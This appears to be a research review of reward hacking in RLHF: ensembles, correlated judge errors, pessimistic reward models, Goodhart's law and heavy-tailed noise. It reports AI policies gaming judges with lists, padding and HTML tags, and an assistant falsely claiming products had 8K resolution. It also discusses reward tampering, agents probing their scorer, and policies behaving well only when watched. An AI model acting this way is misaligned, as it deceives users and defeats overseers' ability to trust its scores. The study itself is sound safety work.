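The disagreement penalty seems to have worked as intended. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5 times during training on their mean, but only about 20% with the penalty. But unlike human biases, randomly flipped labels don't consistently favour one kind of answer, so this noise may be unusually easy for an ensemble to handle.

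Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference data for two of their three tasks, were less optimistic. They concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. They pretrained T5, a language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare "pretrain ensembles", whose five members came from different pretraining runs, with "finetune ensembles", whose members all came from the same run.

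The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet more than half the time, two models from different pretraining runs gave their top scores to different summaries out of the same 16.

| Judge (3-billion-parameter models) | Win rate against the starting policy, best-of-n summaries |
|---|---|
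| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90% |

A larger T5 reward model judged the wins, and because it was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles, it may have shared some of their errors. When PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences, judged the outputs, pretrain ensembles again did better on summaries, but the types of ensemble did not differ significantly on a helpfulness task. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

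With RL, the larger T5 model's scores sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This was most common with single reward models, but it also happened in many runs with finetune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles, it happened only when the members were the smallest size. PaLM 2's verdicts showed more overoptimization than the T5 scores did, so the T5 figures probably understate the problem.

### Why pretraining matters

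A reward model gets most of its internal features from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly adjusts how those features affect the score. Members of a finetune ensemble start with identical features, so they are likely to score an unfamiliar answer similarly. Members of a pretrain ensemble start from different random weights and are pretrained on different samples of text, so their errors are less alike.

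Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by having one reward model choose the best of n answers and others score its choice. Models from the same pretraining run as the choosing model gave the chosen answers higher scores than models from other runs did, and the gap did not disappear in larger models. Models from the same run apparently shared some of the errors that had led it to choose those answers.

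Even in the pretrain ensembles, members shared errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After RL against the ensemble, or against any of three of its five members, roughly 50% of answers did. Summaries roughly doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

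The labellers in this dataset showed no overall preference for lists, so the reward models probably all made the same mistake in predicting the labellers' judgments, a failure of label robustness that the ensemble could not detect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a method for merging several experts into one reward model, describes two such ensembles. One uses separate output layers on a shared network, and the other gives each member its own low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. *UMM-RM* reports that an earlier comparison found the adapters more effective against reward hacking.

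Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), a 2024 method by Ramé and colleagues, take even less compute to run. The developer fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights, which leaves one network to evaluate instead of K. Averaging makes sense only if corresponding weights have similar functions in each network, so the models normally start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this work covered only finetune ensembles, so it lacks the diversity that helped most in their experiments. The merged model also produces only one score, so developers cannot use disagreement between models to decide when to lower it.

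### The limit set by correlated errors

A short formula gives the most that averaging can achieve. Suppose each of K judges has an error with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean's error combines K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by K²:

variance of the mean's error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. If ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ² with five judges and approaches 0.5σ² as the number of judges grows.

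Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to best-of-n. If v is the variance of the mean's error and large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, then on average the winning answer's score exceeds its quality by at most

√(2v log n)

apart from any constant error that affects all of a prompt's answers equally. The limit grows slowly with n, so a smaller v allows a much larger search before the limit reaches the same level.

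| Judges | Variance of the mean's error | Limit for best-of-1,000 | n at which the limit reaches 3.7σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | σ² | 3.7σ | 1,000 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 2.9σ | 100,000 |
| Infinitely many, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 2.6σ | 1 million |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.2σ² | 1.7σ | 10¹⁵ |

Five independent judges would be much better than infinitely many judges with a correlation of 0.5. The correlated judges still give useful protection in best-of-n, where drawing 100 times as many answers takes a lot of compute. The calculation is less reassuring for RL, because σ² and ρ can change as the policy moves to new kinds of answers. Afrin and Shihab warn that their guarantee may not hold when the policy and its errors change together during training.

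Disagreement cannot reveal the errors that all the judges share. If the judges have no constant differences in their scores, the expected variance between them is

σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K

With five judges, raising the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the expected variance among their scores from 0.4σ² to 0.08σ², so the judges appear more certain. But the variance of the mean's error rises from 0.6σ² to 0.92σ², which makes their average less reliable.

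Changing how the scores are combined cannot correct an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give an answer an 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five may overrate it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so developers need outside information to tell them apart, such as a human check or a program that tests the answer. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this point. Disagreement can still be useful when the judges' errors differ. Bukharin and colleagues found that errors differed on a trained attacker's answers but not on ordinary ones.

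Afrin and Shihab also ran a small test in which five judges chose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Picking the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 10% of problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Using the minimum score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting the judges based on their correlations each gave 10.8%, which was not a statistically clear improvement on the mean. Because the policy was weak, only 41% of problems had any correct solution among the 32, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

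### Panels of language-model judges

Using language models from different companies is one way to try to make an ensemble more independent than copies of one reward model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli counted the majority answer as correct.

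The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent judges with

effective judges = K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

which gives about 2.2 for the panel of nine. At the same correlation, no panel of any size could exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of questions.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.44 and the panel's accuracy was 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%. A panel may still be a sensible choice for a developer who has no correct labels and so can't tell which judge is best. But weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using a standard method to estimate their error patterns, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

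Some of the shared errors came from ambiguous questions on which people also disagreed. On the clearest questions, the panel of nine did better but was still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different developers helped only a little. Models from the same developer had slightly more similar errors on average, but the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. If this link with accuracy continues, judges will share a larger fraction of their errors as they improve.

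A similar problem appears when language models answer questions themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% scored by the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Neither of these panels was tested against a policy trained to maximize the panel's score. Nothing would keep such a policy to questions where the judges' errors cancel, so the effective number of judges on ordinary questions may overstate how much protection a panel gives in RL.

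### Pessimism without a second opinion

A pessimistic judge tries never to overrate an output, even if this means underrating many good ones. Suppose J is no higher than V on every reachable output. Let a be the output with the highest judge score and b the one with the highest true value. Then

V(a) ≥ J(a) ≥ J(b)

so choosing a instead of b loses at most V(b) − J(b), the amount by which the judge underrates the best output. For example, a judge might give a familiar answer worth 6.5 a score of 6, and an unusual answer worth 9 a score of 5. The optimizer picks the familiar answer and loses 2.5 points of true value.

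True value could still fall during training, but never below the judge's score. This condition is weaker than value robustness, because a judge that gave every output the lowest possible score would also meet it. A useful method has to lower undeserved scores without lowering other scores too much.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed such a method for designing things like proteins and robots from a fixed set of past experiments. Their model predicts how well a design will perform. At each training step, they start from known designs and take 50 gradient steps towards higher predicted performance. They then train the model on

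loss = ½ × (average squared error on known designs) + α × (average score of the designs found − average score of the known designs)

The first term keeps the predictions accurate on known designs, and the second lowers the scores of designs the optimizer finds. This resembles adversarial training, but it doesn't require measuring how good the new designs really are. A larger α makes the model more pessimistic.

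Trabucco and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the designs found score no higher on average than their true values. The proof assumes that true performance changes only gradually from one design to the next, and it relies on a simplified mathematical model of how neural networks learn. The result is about an average, so the scoring model could still overrate individual designs. It covers optimizers that start from known designs and take no more steps than the search used in training, though the exact bound for the final design includes an extra error term that depends on distance.

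Across seven design tasks, the pessimistic method averaged a normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for optimizing against the mean of an ensemble, 0.829 for optimizing against the minimum, and 0.750 for a single ordinary model. Both ensembles did better than the pessimistic method on a task involving short DNA sequences. These scores count only the best of 128 proposed designs per task, so a method could propose many poor designs and still score well. In RLHF, users see the policy's typical answers, so a low success rate would matter much more.

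Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, applied a similar idea to language models. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize

(average score of its own best-of-n choices − average score of a reference policy's answers) + β × (loss on the preference data)

In each round, the reward model scores n answers to a prompt, and training lowers the score of the highest-scoring answer relative to the reference answers. The preference data limit how far scores can fall, because lowering the scores of answers people clearly preferred would raise the loss. A smaller β makes the model more pessimistic.

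PET could in principle correct an error that every member of an ensemble shares. For example, if a reward model overrates lists and the preference data don't support those high scores, training can lower them without increasing the loss much. A bias towards length would be harder to correct, because labellers did slightly prefer longer summaries, and a model that ignored length would predict their choices less well. PET also gives no way to distinguish an unusual answer with an undeserved high score from one that is better than anything in the data.

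Choosing summaries by best-of-n with the pessimistic reward model raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO and no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the original data but generally performed as well as or better than policies from several leading methods. A KL penalty discourages all large changes, including improvements, so it would be useful to remove it safely.

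Their theoretical guarantee is narrower. They prove that best-of-n with the pessimistic model performs about as well as best-of-n with any other reward model, provided the preference data cover the answers the other model would choose. The proof assumes that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and treats the reward behind those choices as the truth, so the guarantee concerns the label standard rather than true value. It does not extend to PPO, which can reach answers that best-of-n would almost never draw, so only the experiments support dropping the KL penalty with PPO.

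## Which forms of Goodhart's law survive a perfectly robust judge?

Adversarial training, ensembles and pessimistic scores all reduce a judge's errors without eliminating them. Suppose one of these methods worked perfectly, so that no search could find an output the judge got wrong. If "wrong" meant only "different from what the labellers would say", optimization could still do harm. How much harm depends on why the score differs from the true value.

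The economist Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law in 1975. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had a stable relationship with it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that the relationship usually broke down once the measure became a target. Goodhart's observation does not explain why this happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

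### Four ways a measure can fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but height is only part of what makes a good player, so the team will probably be less impressive than its height suggests. The same can happen with answer length. If a reward model has learned that longer answers tend to be better, the longest of 100 answers will probably be better than average, but some of its length will be wordiness and its score will be too high.

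In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between measure and goal breaks down outside the usual range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind is stronger than they were designed for. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. The researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

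Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the indicator doesn't raise the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. Informative answers are often long because the information takes space, but a policy that pads its answers makes them longer without making them more informative. This failure can occur at ordinary lengths, whereas the extremal one appears only when answers get unusually long. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* also notes that causal failures don't require much optimization pressure.

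Manheim and Garrabrant limit causal Goodhart to interventions, in which someone changes the thing being measured instead of selecting from existing cases. By this definition, RL is more exposed to it than best-of-n, because best-of-n picks from answers the original policy wrote, where length still correlates with content, while RL changes how the policy writes. In the gold-model experiment, RL at first needed a larger increase in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Causal Goodhart would produce this pattern, but other differences between the two methods could also explain it.

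In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals games the measure. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled operations to free up staff or made patients wait in ambulances outside. Thomas and Uminsky report that 90% of patients waited less than four hours according to official figures, but only 69% said so in a survey. A policy could similarly hide the weakest part of its argument at the end of a long answer if it learned that its judge pays little attention there.

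*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because height remains as good a measure of basketball ability as it ever was, and a seven-foot player is still better on average than a shorter one. This is a fair point about overoptimization too. Ordinary noise makes the results of optimization fall short of what the proxy predicts, but it doesn't make them get worse as optimization continues. Noise with very heavy tails can make them get worse, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024).

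### What each kind of robustness removes

The table shows what would happen to each form under a judge that was perfectly robust in one of the three senses.

| Form | Perturbation robustness | Label robustness | Value robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Survives | Removes the judge's own noise, but not haphazard errors in the labellers' average verdict | Loss of at most 2ε |
| Extremal | Survives | Removes the judge's bad extrapolation, but not labellers' mistakes about unfamiliar outputs | Loss of at most 2ε |
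| Causal | Survives | Removes cues that only the judge overrates, but not cues that mislead labellers | Loss of at most 2ε |
| Adversarial | Survives, except for exploits that rely on small edits | Removes tricks that fool only the judge, but not manipulation of labellers | Loss of at most 2ε |

Perturbation robustness does so little because the effects of small edits can add up. Suppose a judge adds 0.01 points for every extra word. A one-word change barely affects its score, so it would pass most stability tests, but a policy can still gain 5 points by adding 500 words. Perturbation robustness would still stop exploits that depend on a typo or a stray symbol.

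Label robustness helps much more. It even removes some of the labellers' noise, because H is an average verdict and one labeller's slip on one answer doesn't affect it. The remaining noise is in the average itself, for example because labellers happen to know the subject of one answer but not of another.

Cues that mislead the labellers are a more serious problem. A calculation based on an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that they can cause overoptimization even when the judge matches the labellers exactly. A policy can give three answers, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. At the start it gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Suppose the labellers' verdict is

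H = 0.6 × true value + 0.4 × cue

where the cue is something like a confident tone. If only the third answer has it (a cue of 1, against 0 for the others), the labellers rate the answers 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and a label-robust judge with no error gives the same scores. When RL uses a KL penalty with weight λ, the policy with the highest penalized reward gives each answer with a probability proportional to

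original probability × e^(J/λ)

A smaller λ therefore means harder optimization.

| Weight of KL penalty (λ) | Share of worst answer | Average score from judge and labellers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

True value rises and then falls well below where it started, while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, but here the judge never makes a mistake by the labellers' standard, so adversarial training would have nothing to correct.

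Under value robustness, the limit of 2ε applies to all four forms because it depends only on the size of the judge's errors, not their cause. But the last column of the table depends on two assumptions that may not hold: that a judge can tell how valuable an output is by reading it, and that the optimizer receives the score the judge computed.

### When the value depends on what happens next

Whether advice is good or bad depends largely on what happens after the conversation ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping assistant and a customer simulated by a larger language model. Only the assistant could see the table of product features. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, and up to 1, depending on the price, for buying a suitable product.

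When Liang and colleagues trained the assistant on ratings that customers gave straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one case, the trained assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

A judge that reads only the conversation cannot be value-robust here. The sentence "This television has 8K resolution" looks the same whether it is true or false. If it is worth 1 when true and −1 when false, any single score will be off by at least 1 in one of the two cases. So ε is at least 1, and the guarantee that the loss is at most 2ε allows a loss of 2, which is the entire scale. Making the judge harder to fool wouldn't change this, because the information it needs isn't in the text.

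Scoring the sentence by its average value doesn't help either. Suppose the untrained assistant is right 90% of the time when it says a television has 8K. Customers who hear this buy the television, so the sentence is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and the judge gives it 0.8. Admitting that no television has 8K leads to no purchase and scores 0. Training against this judge produces an assistant that always claims to have an 8K television. If the shop has one for only 30% of customers, the claim's average true value is now 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The score of 0.8 was correct for the untrained assistant but became wrong because training changed when the assistant makes the claim.

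*The Compliance Gap* (2026) presents a more general version of the problem, in which the reward depends only on the text and the user's benefit depends only on the behaviour that follows. Two texts can then earn the same reward and lead to very different behaviour. The paper also gives a proof that training will, on average, produce models that promise more than they do. This stronger conclusion relies on the assumption that training favours text that sounds helpful, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the set-up.

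The natural remedy is to give the judge more information. Liang and colleagues simulated what the customer would buy and whether it met their needs, and showed this to the evaluator before asking for a rating. With this change, true utility rose during training and ended above zero. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect to remove the incentive to deceive, as long as the assistant's claims can't influence the simulated outcome. But a wrong simulation can still reward bad advice. A shop's stock is easy to check, but it may take years to learn whether career advice was good.

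### When the optimizer interferes with the score

The 2ε bound also assumes that the output with the highest recorded reward is the one the judge scored highest. If an agent can change the recorded reward, it can replace the judge's score of 2 with a 10, however accurate the 2 was.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls this reward tampering and distinguishes it from reward gaming, which a better reward model could in principle fix. An agent might tamper with the feedback used to train the reward model, the observations it receives, the code that runs it or the memory that stores the reward. The paper mentions that players of *Super Mario World* can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. Preventing tampering depends mostly on secure software and hardware, and little on how well the judge evaluates outputs.

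Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A robot that covers its camera with a picture of a clean room is tampering with the inputs. The judge may assess the picture correctly while the room itself is still dirty. Everitt and colleagues propose design principles meant to remove an agent's incentive for either kind of tampering.

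Demski and Garrabrant describe one such approach, in which an agent uses its current scoring function to evaluate the expected outcome of each plan, including any plan to replace that function. If the current function rewards clean rooms, it will give a low score to a plan that leaves the room dirty, even if the replacement would output a high number. This removes the incentive to alter the function, though an agent whose goal is to satisfy people might still try to change what people want. Demski and Garrabrant are unsure whether tampering is an extremal failure, a causal one or a fifth form of Goodhart's law.

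This concern now has some empirical support. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside researchers on an incident at OpenAI, concludes that agents under evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

### Which part of the curve would robustness change?

Gao and colleagues used the four forms to interpret their results. In their formulas, α describes how fast the gold score rises with distance d, and β describes how fast those gains shrink. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, with a slope greater than α. They interpret the difference between the two slopes as regressional Goodhart, because some of the optimization selects for noise.

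They also proved that if the noise is independent of quality and normally distributed, the expected gold score rises with the proxy score. Their gold curves eventually fell, so such noise could not be the whole explanation. They expected extremal Goodhart to cause most of the decline and therefore to account for most of β. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart because they thought the GPT-3 models in the experiment were too weak for it.

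If this interpretation is right, a more robust judge would mainly reduce β. Suppose α is 1 and the proxy score rises by 1.5 per unit of distance, reaching 7.5 at d = 5. At that distance, the gold score on the best-of-n curve is back to 0 if β = 0.2, but is 5 and still rising if β = 0. With β = 0, the proxy score would still exceed the gold score by 2.5 points, but more optimization would no longer make the answers worse.

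Collecting fresh labels during training should act on the same part of the curve. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers divided a distance d into k equal rounds and trained a new reward model for each. Assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, the final gold score in RL rises by

βd log k

With β = 0.2, d = 10 and four rounds, the gain is about 2.8. With β = 0, there is no gain, so a judge robust enough to remove β would make the extra rounds unnecessary, at least by this formula. Neither remedy would reduce the regressional part of the gap.

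This is one way to interpret the curves, and the experiment didn't test it directly. Heavy-tailed noise could also contribute to β. Even β = 0 would mean only that answers stopped getting worse by the gold model's standard.

Bukharin and colleagues' results don't quite fit the idea that robustness acts on β alone. In the RL formula with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a distance of about 2.7. With β = 0.25, it is already 2.04 at that distance and eventually reaches 5. So a lower β should produce much better answers as well as a later decline. In the gold-model experiment with Adv-RM, the decline mostly disappeared, but the best gold score rose only slightly.

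If adversarial training teaches the judge to give lower scores to anything unusual, it may lower α as well as β, or it may only slow the policy's movement away from its starting point. Bukharin and colleagues reported progress in training steps, which are hard to convert into distance, so the comparison is rough.

### Is gradient descent an adversary?

Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the adversarial form for agents with goals of their own, but gradient descent, which has no goals, can produce results that look just like an attack. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a policy on grade-school math problems with a small language model as the judge. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The policy had begun to fill its answers with brackets and HTML tags, which fooled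 the judge.

Someone attacking this judge might have found the same trick, but nobody had asked the policy to look for one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) calls this "emergent" exploitation, as opposed to exploitation that an attacker elicits with adversarial inputs.

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) handles the overlap by separating how a proxy fails from what makes it fail. In these terms, "extremal" describes how the relationship between score and quality breaks down, and "adversarial" describes a deliberate attempt to exploit it. The brackets and tags would then be an extremal failure reached by ordinary optimization. This is compatible with Manheim and Garrabrant's account, in which adversaries work by creating or worsening the other kinds of failure. In a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim wrote that all multi-agent failures are really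 single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

So the distinction often makes no difference to someone trying to fix a judge. An answer full of brackets gets the same undeserved score whether gradient descent or a person found it, and correcting that score removes the exploit in both cases.

However, an attacker may look for different outputs than ordinary optimization does. Suppose a judge gives an excellent answer a well-deserved 8 and a worthless answer a 7. Ordinary optimization picks the excellent answer because it scores higher, but an attacker looking for the judge's biggest mistake picks the worthless one. A judge can therefore be safe to optimize against and still fail an adversarial test. This may partly explain why the overoptimized answers that Bukharin and colleagues examined were so much milder than those from their trained attacker.

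The distinction matters more if gradient descent produces a policy that is itself an adversary. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough search space is bound to contain some adversarial strategies, and that these are hard to detect because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. Developers have a chance to notice an extremal failure, because the bad outputs appear as soon as the search reaches them. A policy that behaves well only while a judge is scoring it would earn high scores even from a perfectly value-robust judge, and those scores would be correct. The 2ε bound covers the outputs that training optimizes, but not what the policy does once it can tell that training has ended.

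## How much harm can random error do by itself?

Suppose a judge has no systematic biases and nobody is trying to deceive it, but its scores are often a little off, in ways unrelated to how good the answers are. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law on its own. The simplest model of it is

J = V + Z

where J is the judge's score, as before, and Z is noise that is independent of the true value V. The noise is random in the sense that it varies unpredictably from one answer to another. The judge may still give the same answer the same wrong score every time.

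### Why a high score is partly luck

Suppose V and Z both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. The expected value of V then lies on a straight line as J varies, and the slope of the line is the covariance of V and J divided by the variance of J. Since Z is unrelated to V, the covariance is just Var(V), which gives

expected V given J = J × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

With variances of 1 for value and 0.25 for noise, the multiplier is 0.8, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected value of 2.4. If the two variances are equal, its expected value is 1.5. When the averages are not zero, the multiplier applies to how far the score exceeds its average. Gao and colleagues proved this formula and showed that it also holds approximately when the noise never exceeds a small limit.

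In best-of-n, noise of this kind multiplies the gain by the correlation between J and V. A perfect judge choosing from 1,000 answers would pick one worth 3.24 on average. With a noise variance of 0.25, that average falls to 2.90, and with a variance of 1 it falls to 2.29. The noise lowers the gain, but drawing more answers still helps, so this kind of noise cannot produce the fall in gold scores seen in experiments.

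### How heavy tails change the result

The normal distribution has light tails, meaning extreme values are very rare. A distribution has heavy tails if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t, however small. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws, while a heavy-tailed variable whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws.

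A very high score has to come from high value, high noise or both. If value V and noise Z are both standard normal and add up to 10, an even split is about 70 billion times more likely than 10 from one and 0 from the other. With heavy-tailed variables, a very large sum usually comes from one extreme value. If only the noise has a heavy tail, that extreme value is almost always noise.

Suppose the noise usually has a variance of 0.25, but on one answer in 1,000 the judge misfires and the variance is 100. The misfires lower the judge's overall correlation with true value only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.86.

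| Judge score | Expected value, no misfires | Expected value, with misfires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

At a score of 6, more than 99% of the answers are misfires, and their expected value is close to the average for all answers. So random errors can make true value rise and then fall, even if they favour no particular kind of answer. This noise is technically light-tailed because it mixes two normal distributions, so the expected value would rise again at even higher scores. With heavy-tailed noise, it would stay near the average.

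In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how selecting for higher scores affects true value under several kinds of noise. When true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, selection raises the expected true value until it levels off, at 0.90 if the noise averages 0.1 and at 0.58 if it averages 1. With power-law noise, which has a heavy tail, the expected value rises, then falls sharply and ends up back at 0.5, the average without selection.

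During that fall, score and value become negatively correlated among the top-scoring answers. To score at least m, an answer of value g needs noise of at least m − g. For noise whose probability density falls as 1/x⁴, the average amount by which it exceeds a high threshold is half the threshold. The average score of the answers that pass is therefore

m + (m − g)/2

With m = 10, worthless answers that pass score 15 on average, while perfect answers that pass score 14.5. Worthless answers need a larger random error to pass, and with this kind of noise, the larger the error needed, the further the score exceeds the threshold on average.

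If true value also has a power-law tail, the result depends on whether value or error has the heavier tail. When value does, the correlation between score and value approaches 1 at the top, so a very high score is strong evidence of high value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case, assuming that value has an upper limit and noise does not. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and value, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% can be harmful. Selecting the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, would need a correlation of 0.99995. In one of their examples where both value and noise have power-law tails, the harm begins only at about the top one in 4 million.

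### Benign, weak and strong forms

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify these outcomes by what happens as selection becomes stricter.

| Form | What happens to true value | What happens to the correlation at the top |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Falls to zero |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Not part of the definition |
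| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

Normally distributed noise is benign because choosing high-scoring answers still raises true value, even as the judge gradually loses its ability to rank the best answers against each other. Independent heavy-tailed noise is weak by these definitions because true value falls back to average but no lower. The 2024 paper called this case strong because the correlation turns negative.

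Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the noise to depend on the value. If the two are normal with covariance c, the multiplier in the first formula becomes

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(Z) + 2c)

If the true value has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.25, a score of 3 corresponds to an expected value of about 2.05 when their covariance c is 0.4, and 4 when c is −0.4. The expected value is still a linear function of the score, so it cannot rise and then fall as the score increases.

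Dependence can do much more damage when the noise is heavy-tailed. In their other example, value is never negative and the worst answers have the largest errors. Among answers that score above a high threshold m, expected value is roughly 1/m² if the density of the noise falls as 1/x³, and 1/m³ if it falls as 1/x⁴. At m = 10 these are 0.01 and 0.001, so the lighter tail does more harm here. The example was built to have this property, but it shows that the weight of the tail isn't enough to predict the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which expected value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value.

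### Catastrophic Goodhart

These results concern selecting answers with high scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty can prevent this kind of failure in RLHF. They proved that if the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average score above the target.

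The proof uses a new policy that makes extremely high scores slightly more common. Suppose the original policy has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. The new policy raises that chance to 10/t but otherwise behaves as before.

| Threshold t | Original chance | New chance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |

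The average score rises by about 15 points in every row, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the scores had a standard normal distribution, the change in the first row would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

When true value is light-tailed, such a small KL divergence leaves it almost unchanged. The policy can therefore get an enormous average score and be no better than the one it started from, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. But they also proved that if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

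The first theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. An RL algorithm learns from answers it has sampled, so to find one of these policies it would first have to sample an answer that the original policy writes once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training unfolds.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

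Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret and could have had light or heavy tails.

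Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that output the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy. That is very little reward for so much divergence, whereas the gains in the theorem require little divergence.

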